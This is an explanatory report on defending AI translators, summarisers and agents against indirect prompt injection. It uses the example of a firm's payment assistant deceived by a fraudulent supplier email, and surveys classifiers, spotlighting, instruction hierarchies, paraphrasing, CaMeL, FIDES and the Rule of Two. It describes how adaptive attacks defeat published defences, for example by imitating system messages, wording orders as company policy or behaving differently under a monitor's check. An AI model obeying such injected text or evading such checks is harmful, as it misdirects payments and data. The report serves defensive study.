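The importing firm could leave its translator and payment tool as they are and inspect or alter the text instead. It could check the email before translation, or check the English version before it goes to the payment tool. It could also mark or reword the email so that the translator is less likely to follow instructions in it, or choose a model trained to ignore such instructions. With any of these defences, the assistant can still do everything it could before, so they are fairly easy to add to an existing product.

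### Checking before and after the conversion

An input classifier is a program, often a small language model, that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. The simplest checks look for signs such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, a tool's name or a request for credentials. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) calls this content scanning.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested several defences at Google DeepMind. The attacks tried to make Gemini send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Of the three automated methods used to generate them, Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce ordinary sentences. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, a filter that flags improbable text caught 69 per cent of the Beam Search attacks and none from the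 other two methods.

The researchers set that filter to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless text. At that rate, a firm that gets 10,000 harmless emails a month would have to check about 100 of them by hand.

A check placed after the translator doesn't have to repeat the translator's work, because it reads the same English text as the payment tool.

A later check can also examine what the assistant is about to do. Shi and colleagues built one that shows a second model only the user's request and the assistant's response, not the email. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant is about to message a stranger, the mismatch is obvious whatever language the email was in. The attacker also can't address the second model directly. But the check depends on the request being narrow. If the firm has told its assistant to deal with suppliers' invoices, a payment to a supplier looks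 normal.

In another of their checks, self-reflection, the model examines the retrieved text and its own response together. On Gemini 1.5 Pro this caught at least 98.7 per cent of the attacks from each method, with false alarms on 2 per cent of 10,000 harmless summaries. A separate classifier given the same material caught almost as many attacks, but raised false alarms on 31 per cent of the harmless summaries. The harmless summaries were of spam emails, which the classifier may have confused with the forbidden content it was trained to detect.

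These results did not carry over well to the next model, Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues describe the classifiers' performance on it as "middling".

### Two emails with the same translation

No check on the English text can help if the fraudster's email says exactly what an honest supplier's would. Let h be an honest request to pay a new account and f a fraudulent one, and suppose that a faithful translator T gives the same English for both. Any check G that sees only the translation then gives the same answer for both:

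T(h) = T(f), so G(T(h)) = G(T(f)).

If G refuses 90 per cent of such frauds, it also refuses 90 per cent of the honest requests that read the same.

A check can catch the many frauds that differ from honest requests, for example in their urgency or odd phrasing. But a fraudster who has seen one genuine invoice can copy its style. *PARSE* (2026) similarly describes Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, as unable to detect attacks that imitate legitimate professional text.

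Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that an injection can happen by accident, when a model acts on instructions meant for a human reader. The line "please pay within 30 days" on a legitimate invoice is an instruction of this kind.

### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose marking outside text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. They call this spotlighting, and it has three versions:

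- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text, and the developer tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding turns the text into base64 or another code, which the model decodes as it works.

They tested these on 1,000 documents that each contained an order to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the order in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of cases when asked for a summary. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero.

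Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 could still do most of them.

These models date from 2023, and the test was lenient because it counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. An assistant that wrote the summary and then also followed the order would have passed. Several attacks on real products worked this way. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser measure, though.

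An attacker who knows the marks can imitate them, and for this reason Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random mark each time. If the mark has k characters from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is

1 / Nᵏ.

With five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

Encoding can turn the defence into a helper function for the attacker. ROT13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. If the developer marks text with ROT13, an attacker can send an order already written in ROT13. The order is gibberish to a filter that scans the email, but the defence converts it into plain English just before the model reads it. Hines and colleagues recommend base64 instead and describe it as one-way. The term is a little loose, because anyone can reverse base64,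 but it would be very hard to find ordinary text whose base64 form reads as an English sentence.

The language of the email matters too. In their version, Shi and colleagues insert a special token every eight characters, which seems to work mainly by breaking up the word fragments that the model reads. They expect this to be weak in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. A firm that translates foreign mail may well need to accept both languages.

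Spotlighting might stop the importer's translator from obeying the email, but the model translates the marked Portuguese into unmarked English. The payment tool therefore reads the same sentence in the notes as it would without spotlighting.

### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can train the model to give some sources more authority than others, instead of marking the text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool results.

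The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should agree to a customer's request to speak Spanish, but not to an order to sell a car for a dollar. For conflicting instructions, the researchers trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it hadn't seen them. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

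The training increased robustness by up to 63 per cent across the main tests, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack it had not covered. In two tests, the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

In one of their examples, the developer asks for a translation into Spanish, and the text contains an order to output only a particular function call. The ordinary model outputs the call. The model trained this way translates the order into Spanish and leaves the function's name unchanged. A careless program that searched the translation for function calls would still find one.

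Ranking also works only if each piece of text reaches the model with the right rank. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, found that the software around coding agents can pass outside text to the model as a user's message, which gives it a user's authority.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and takes into account how serious a violation is.

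Google took a related approach with Gemini 2.5, training it on successful attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues then wrote new attacks against the trained model. Across six combinations of attack method and task, the average success rate fell from about 89 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 42 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The highest rate on the new model was 94.6 per cent, for TAP attacks through a calendar entry. Gemini 2.5 also scored well on a public leaderboard of general ability.

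Before writing the new attacks, the researchers tried ones they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have thought Gemini 2.5 much safer than it was.

### Rewriting as a defence

Rewriting an email can also disable an injected order that works only because of its exact wording. Shi and colleagues credit this defence to Jain and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 against jailbreaks that end in a string of nonsense. A second model paraphrases the text and drops the nonsense. It may also refuse to paraphrase an obvious attack, so that the main model never sees it.

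The table gives the attack success rates that Shi and colleagues measured on Gemini 1.5, with attacks written against the undefended model.

| Attack method | Flash, no defence (%) | Flash, paraphrased (%) | Pro, no defence (%) | Pro, paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97.6 | 1.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| Beam Search | 84.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.8 |
| TAP | 82.4 | 40.0 | 87.8 | 36.4 |

Paraphrasing worked about as well against Actor Critic's ordinary sentences as against Beam Search's strange ones, so an attack can depend on its exact wording even when it reads naturally. TAP's attacks survived paraphrasing much more often.

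Paraphrasing helped only marginally on Gemini 2.0, possibly because attacks on newer models depend less on persuasive wording. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and paraphrasing does little to weaken an instruction that already works in plain words.

Rewriting didn't reduce the quality of the assistant's summaries in these tests, but the researchers measured quality on spam emails. They warn that paraphrasing could do real damage to complicated or detailed text. The importing firm's emails contain account numbers, amounts and due dates, any of which a paraphraser might get wrong. *PARSE* adds that paraphrasing rewrites legitimate authoritative wording along with the attacks. This could matter in a contract, where "must" and "should" mean different things. Each rewrite also requires an extra call to a model.

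Developers can try to limit the damage through the paraphraser's instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests a paraphraser alongside delimiters and guardrail models, instructs its paraphraser not to add content or explanations.

An attack designed to survive rewriting should rely on its meaning rather than its wording. The fraudulent supplier's email already does this, since a good paraphrase of it keeps the request that the firm pay a new account.

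Shi and colleagues also repeated their tests on Gemini 2.0 with attacks written against the defended model. They tried three attack methods on eight defences, including paraphrasing. The new attacks did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the rest. The researchers suspect that the defended model gave the attack methods poor feedback, which made a successful attack harder to find without making the model safe.

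Translating an email into another language and back could remove odd wording in the same way, and a summary could leave out the attacker's sentence. But the rewriting model also reads the attacker's text. It may obey an instruction in it, as translators sometimes did in Hermon and colleagues' experiments, or preserve a forgery, as some summarisers did in Dabirsiaghi's.

Rewriting can even help an attack that gets through it. The odd phrasing that might have alerted a clerk or a classifier is gone.

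### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most tests of defences are too easy. They say developers usually try a fixed list of old attacks, or a general attack method that takes no account of the defence, while a real attacker can study the defence and keep trying.

Researchers attacked each of 12 published defences in a loop. The attacker proposed some text, scored how well it worked, and used the best attempts to write new ones. In the version they used most against agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight variations at a time, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and the loop could query the target up to 800 times. Other versions used reinforcement learning, mathematical optimisation or human competitors.

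The table compares fixed or weak attacks with the researchers' automated ones.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed or weak attacks (%) | Adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates text with delimiters | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21 | 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 0 | 99 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 8 | 100 |
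| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | 62 | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 5 | 96 |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26 | 94 |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0 | 71 |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 0 | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | 0 | 80 |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its tool calls | 0 | 89 |

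These figures come from the paper's chart, as Willison transcribes it. For Model Armor, the chart differs from the paper's detailed results, in which fixed attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. The figure of 80 for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

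The successful attacks differed by type of defence:

- Prompts that stress the user's request failed against text that presented the attacker's task as a necessary first step towards that request.
- Models trained against known attacks often obeyed text that imitated a system message.
- Classifiers missed orders worded like routine company policy. The attack loop could see the classifier's confidence score and use it to improve the next attempt.
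- Data Sentinel failed when the attacker redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it.
- MELON's second run asks the model only to summarise the material, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. The attackers wrote text that behaved differently when the task was a summary.

The search also tried base64, other encodings and several languages, though nobody had suggested them. An attacker who uses an automated search may therefore find conversion attacks without planning to.

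### How far the result reaches

The 99 per cent result that Nasr and colleagues report for spotlighting is weak evidence about datamarking or encoding. They describe only the version with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against.

They also gave the attacker a lot of help. Someone who emails the importing firm doesn't see a classifier's confidence score and would attract attention by making 800 attempts. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it in private. Shi and colleagues estimate that developing a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash costs less than $10.

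The success rates depend heavily on the model. With GPT-5 Mini and no defence, the search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced that to 47 per cent, PIGuard to 49 per cent and Model Armor to 56 per cent, while PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would have raised these rates. The agent tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo and left out its simulated bank, the part closest to the importing firm's situation.

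Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39 per cent with PIGuard, the classifier that resisted attacks best. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching barely reduced task completion, but on this model they also stopped almost none of the adaptive attacks.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. Most individual attempts failed, and under 1 per cent of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting worked. But one skilled attacker can find a wording that works and send it to many companies.

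Nasr and colleagues hope that harder tests will lead to reliable defences. Willison doesn't expect any soon, given how completely the tested defences failed. He has long argued that stopping 99 per cent of attacks isn't good enough in security, because a determined attacker will look for the 1 per cent that work.

*ROPE* (2026) tests a later defence alongside eleven others, using both fixed and adaptive attacks. It reports near-perfect security with a smaller loss of usefulness than the best alternatives. The developers ran this comparison themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an attack by outsiders with a reason to break the defence. ROPE enforces rules about where the values in a tool call came from, rather than trying to recognise an attack in the text. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the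 attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios.

Defences that work on the text are still worth having if they are cheap and don't block too much legitimate work. They stop careless attackers and can make others try more times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the search typically needed 13 queries to find its first successful attack without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. But none of these defences guarantees that the next attack will fail. The importing firm should use them to reduce the number of hostile messages that reach its assistant, and set the limits on its payment tool assuming that some will get through.

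## Designs that limit what converted text can do

A payment tool can be safe even when the translator isn't, as long as nothing in the translation can make the tool pay the wrong person. Designs of this kind treat a model's output as untrusted input to the next program. The importing firm would treat its assistant's English notes like a form that a stranger had filled in on its website.

OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues security risks in software, has names for the firm's two main mistakes. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to another program without adequate checks, as the firm did when it let the payment tool act on the notes. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The firm's system could pay any bank account, although nearly all the firm's payments go to known suppliers.

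### A model with tools and a model without

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a clerk asks for a translation of a supplier's latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $EMAIL and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a translation of $EMAIL. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the result as $ENGLISH, and displays it to the clerk when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model can pass these variables on but can't read their contents.

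If the email contains an order to make a payment, the quarantined model may follow it and write a false translation. But it has no tool for paying anyone, and the privileged model never reads the order. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when that output is a choice from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", and the controller has checked that the answer is on the list.

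Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one badly designed new feature could undo the protection by passing untrusted text to the privileged model. It also doesn't protect a user who pastes a hostile passage into the chat, because the privileged model treats all user input as trusted.

The importing firm would have a more serious problem if the clerk also asked the assistant to pay the invoice. The quarantined model would extract the account number from the translation, the controller would store it as $ACCOUNT, and the privileged model would call the payment tool with $ACCOUNT. Both models would have worked correctly, but the firm would have paid into the fraudster's account.

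*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, points out this gap. Willison (2025) reproduces its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can put text in the notes makes the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant sends the document there.

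### CaMeL and the wrong account number

DeepMind's remedy is a system called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Its privileged model writes a whole program from the user's request alone, before any model reads the email. For the clerk's request, the program might look like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email("supplier")
english = quarantined_model("Translate into English", email)
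account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", english)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", english)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which accepts only a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", although they are closer to provenance labels than to the file references that Hardy proposed. The translation inherits the email's tags and passes them on to the account number.

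Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its inputs and their tags against a policy. A policy for `send_money` could block any account number that came from an email, which would stop the program at its last line. In Willison's example of an assistant that sends email, the system can ask the user about an unknown recipient but needs no approval for a known one. The importing firm could do the same with bank accounts.

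The program and the policy protect against different attacks. Because the program exists before any model reads the email, the email can't add a step to it, such as a second payment. The policy stops the email from supplying a bad value for an existing step. Without a suitable policy, CaMeL would pay the fraudster just as Willison's design would.

CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs, so it may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, an extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole program before it calls any tool. It turns the program into a diagram of every path that execution could take, then checks rules against the diagram. One of their sample rules is

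AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) ).

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced, so the program must never send money if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. The clerk's program breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it, show the privileged model the offending path and ask for a better one. A new version could take the account number from the firm's ledger, but it would also have to take the amount from somewhere other than the invoice, perhaps the original purchase order.

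CaMeLoT sorts values into four levels of trust and puts the quarantined model's output at the bottom, below text that comes straight from an outside source. The English translation would therefore get a lower trust level than the Portuguese email, the opposite of what the firm's developer had assumed.

Checking a program before it runs has limits. CaMeLoT doesn't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for any number and may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a limit on the amount, still have to be checked when the program runs. Any check on a tool call is also exposed to the parsing mismatches that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe.

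### When a summary becomes another agent's instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a group of agents isn't safe even when every member uses CaMeL, with an attack that depends on a summary.

The researchers built three agents on GPT-5.2. One could query a database of job applicants, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator assigned work to both. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

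The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs as they did without the attack. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into a plain-language request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model processed the planted order as part of a trusted request. The model wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the details to the attacker.

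Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The importing firm's notes have the same effect, and putting CaMeL inside the translator would not change that.

The researchers also offer a proof that the problem is general. If agents can use the result of one tool call when they write the next, and one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data, then at least one possible user request will let that data influence another agent's plan. The assumption that agents can reuse results already implies most of the conclusion, but it is reasonable, since passing results along is much of what such agents are for.

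Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels to the next. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries sealed values with their tags attached. In the test with the applicants, the messaging agent would receive a trusted instruction to send the enclosed text to Julie, and its privileged model would never read the text.

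To measure the effect, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent is about nine attacks out of 4,745, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how much multi-CaMeL adds. The test with the applicants is more persuasive because it shows how the failure happens. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against concluding that it would resist an attacker who adapts.

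These tests used no policies, so they measure only whether an attacker can change the agents' steps. The attack in the supplier's email works without changing those steps. Without a policy, Multi-CaMeL would deliver the fraudster's account number to the payment agent in a sealed variable, and the payment agent would use it. Choi and colleagues' forged records also change facts rather than steps, and some of them got past CaMeL when it ran without policies.

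### How much work CaMeL agents get done

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes 67 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. They give no matching figure for an undefended agent, and the reference they cite for the number lists a different paper.

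Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a better comparison on newer models. They used AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents, and removed 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written. On the remaining 112 tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across all five, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

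Some of this loss comes from having to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out what it contains, but CaMeL's privileged model has to know the format in advance, so the researchers added a description of each tool's output to both benchmarks. A firm would have to do this once for each of its own tools.

Using two models also takes longer. Tallam and Miller estimate that a request in which the quarantined model reviews ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest putting many items into one request to the quarantined model. That would save time, but a hostile email could then affect how the model reads the other nine.

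### FIDES and yes-or-no answers

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses labels and sealed variables, but it doesn't require a complete program in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time, and FIDES hides a value from the planner only if reading it would lower the trust level of the planner's conversation. For example, the planner might see an email's date, with a sealed variable in place of the body.

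To show how a narrow answer lets the planner choose its next step, Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. FIDES would handle this as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which arrive as sealed variables.
2. It asks a quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and allows only a yes or a no.
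3. It opens that answer, which is the only part of the result it sees.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another sealed variable.
5. The planner creates the calendar entry from the sealed details.

Software restricts the quarantined model to a yes or no as it writes, so the model can't answer with a paragraph of instructions. FIDES also includes the type of an answer in its label. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on a free-form translation of the same email.

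The importing firm could have the quarantined model answer only whether each email asks for a change of account. If the answer is yes, the email goes to a clerk. If the fraudster manages to get a no, the firm pays the account on file, so neither answer helps him much.

A narrow answer can still be false, however. A yes should not trigger a payment to the new account, because the fraudster wrote the email and can easily make the answer yes. A planner could also combine the answers to 67 yes-or-no questions about an email to reconstruct a 20-digit account number, since 2⁶⁷ is more than 10²⁰. A policy that permits single-bit answers therefore needs to limit their number.

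Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without narrow answers, because most of the benchmark's tasks don't need them. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
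|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

The policies stopped every attack on both FIDES and the basic agent. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The policies therefore provide the security, and the sealed variables mainly keep the agent useful under them. The travel tasks were an exception, because their policies blocked few of the basic agent's actions and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

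The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to either mark more fields as untrusted and complete fewer tasks, or miss some attacks.

### Six patterns for translators and summarisers

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs and applies them to ten imagined products, including an email assistant and a tool for screening CVs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

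The paper doesn't sort the patterns by kind of conversion, but its descriptions suggest the following match.

| Pattern | How it works | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Unsuitable, because the model can't read the text | Unsuitable for the same reason |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Suits a routine such as translating and filing | Suits a routine such as sending a summary to a named person |
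| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Poor, because a translation is free text | Good for many documents if fixed categories are enough |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Good when a person reads the result | Good when a person reads the result |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Good when a tool needs part of the result, if policies check the values | Good under the same condition |
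| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Poor, because the text to translate has to stay | Good for trusted documents and untrusted users |

Map-reduce best shows how a summary can be useful but restricted. In one of the ten examples, a shopping assistant summarises product reviews. A separate model reads each review and marks it against fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the assistant adds up the marks. A hostile review can claim every good quality, as an ordinary fake review can, but neither can change the marks that other reviews receive.

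In another example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the most a malicious file can then do is get counted as an invoice. This is true only if the model that writes the email doesn't also read the files.

The supplier's email also shows the weakness of checking only the form of an answer. The paper suggests, among other safeguards, requiring the isolated model to return a number. This would block a paragraph of instructions but let through the fraudster's account number. The firm could avoid this by asking the model for the invoice number instead and taking the account from its own ledger.

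Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report no attacks on working versions of the ten products, so their case for the patterns rests on argument. That argument is fairly strong where a design removes a tool or a channel, but weaker where safety depends on a developer choosing the right format for an answer.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a simpler rule for developers, called the Agents Rule of Two. As Willison quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

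- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available, but he objected that Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs together with the power to change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter, for example in an isolated test area. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

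The importing firm's system has all three properties because it reads strangers' mail, can access the firm's bank account and sends money. The firm could split the work between a translator that can only read and translate the mail, and a payment agent that never reads mail. But if the payment agent reads the translator's notes, it is reading the supplier's email in English and has all three properties again. Because the rule applies to a single session, a developer who considers the notes the assistant's own work could believe that both agents comply.

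### Approved recipients and spending limits

An allowlist is a list of permitted values, such as the bank accounts that the firm already uses. If the payment tool can pay only those accounts, it will reject a payment to the fraudster's account, regardless of who requested it or in what language. An allowlist requires no second model or labels, and the importing firm could probably add one in an afternoon.

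The list protects the firm only if the assistant can't change it. If the assistant can edit supplier records, the fraudster need only email a request to update the account details, and the payment for the next genuine invoice will go to the new account. The approved recipients must also be trustworthy. Willison recommended in 2023 that assistants display links and images only from approved sites that won't leak data, but the EchoLeak attack bypassed Microsoft's list through an approved service that forwarded requests.

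A spending limit doesn't try to identify the fraud and only reduces what it can cost. If the limit is L per day and the firm takes d days to notice, the loss is at most

L × d.

If the limit is €5,000 a day and nobody notices the attack for three weeks, the firm could still lose €105,000. A limit on each payment doesn't restrict the total, because the attacker can ask for several. A low limit also blocks payment of large genuine invoices until somebody approves them by hand, so the $500 daily default that Bankr describes would suit few importers.

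### Asking a person to approve

Most of these designs refer difficult cases to a person. In 2023 Willison called human approval the best defence then available, but predicted it would work badly because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its limitations. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

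None of these works measures how often people approve a harmful request from an AI agent. Approval fatigue is a plausible and widely shared fear, but these works support it only with expert opinion and anecdotes. They offer better evidence that users can lack the information to judge a request, such as the misleading approval message in Choi and colleagues' attack on Claude Code.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give further reasons why user approval may fail. An assistant that manages files may ask its user to approve commands that only an expert could understand. An attacker can hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, so even a vigilant user would see nothing wrong. A hijacked coding agent could avoid the approval step by adding a reference to a malicious package to the user's code. When the program fails to run, the user may install the package themselves.

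The importing firm could improve its chances of catching the fraud by changing the question it asks the clerk. "Pay Almeida Lda €48,000?" looks normal to a clerk who expects an invoice from Almeida. A more useful message would tell the clerk that the account number came from this morning's email and differs from the one on file. CaMeL and FIDES both keep the information needed to write that message. Ordinary software should write it, because a model that has read the email might repeat the fraudster's explanation for the change.

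The firm should also ask for approval less often. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers of checks for CaMeL. The system would read public or openly labelled data after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and require multi-factor approval for bank transfers and other irreversible actions. The arrangement is sensible, but they didn't test it on CaMeL. Their claim that such tiers preserve over 90 per cent of legitimate work comes from studies of other access-control systems.

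### Rules that somebody has to write

CaMeL, CaMeLoT and FIDES protect the firm only as well as the policies written for them. The importing firm could write one for its payment tool fairly easily, but Tallam and Miller point out that a large company may have hundreds of tools and end up with rules that duplicate or contradict one another. They recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a language designed for them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds it hard enough to think through security policies himself and is nervous about any design that expects users to do it.

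A policy can also permit something that its author never intended. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of the untrusted transaction but let the planner see the amounts. The planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This did not violate the policy, because the planner had read only trusted data. But an outsider could presumably trigger the same action by making an unusually large transfer.

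Loss of function is hardest to avoid in tasks where the user wants a stranger's text to determine what happens next. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these by design, because reading the file lowered the trust level of everything that followed. Paying bills is largely this kind of work, and a stronger model would not remove the conflict between the task and the restriction.

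Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that developers can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, and advise them to build agents for particular jobs. The importing firm would then have to give up an assistant that handles whatever suppliers ask for. It could instead have a program that matches invoice numbers to purchase orders, checks that nobody has already paid the bill, and pays the account on file. The translator would send everything else to a clerk, including any request to use a new account.
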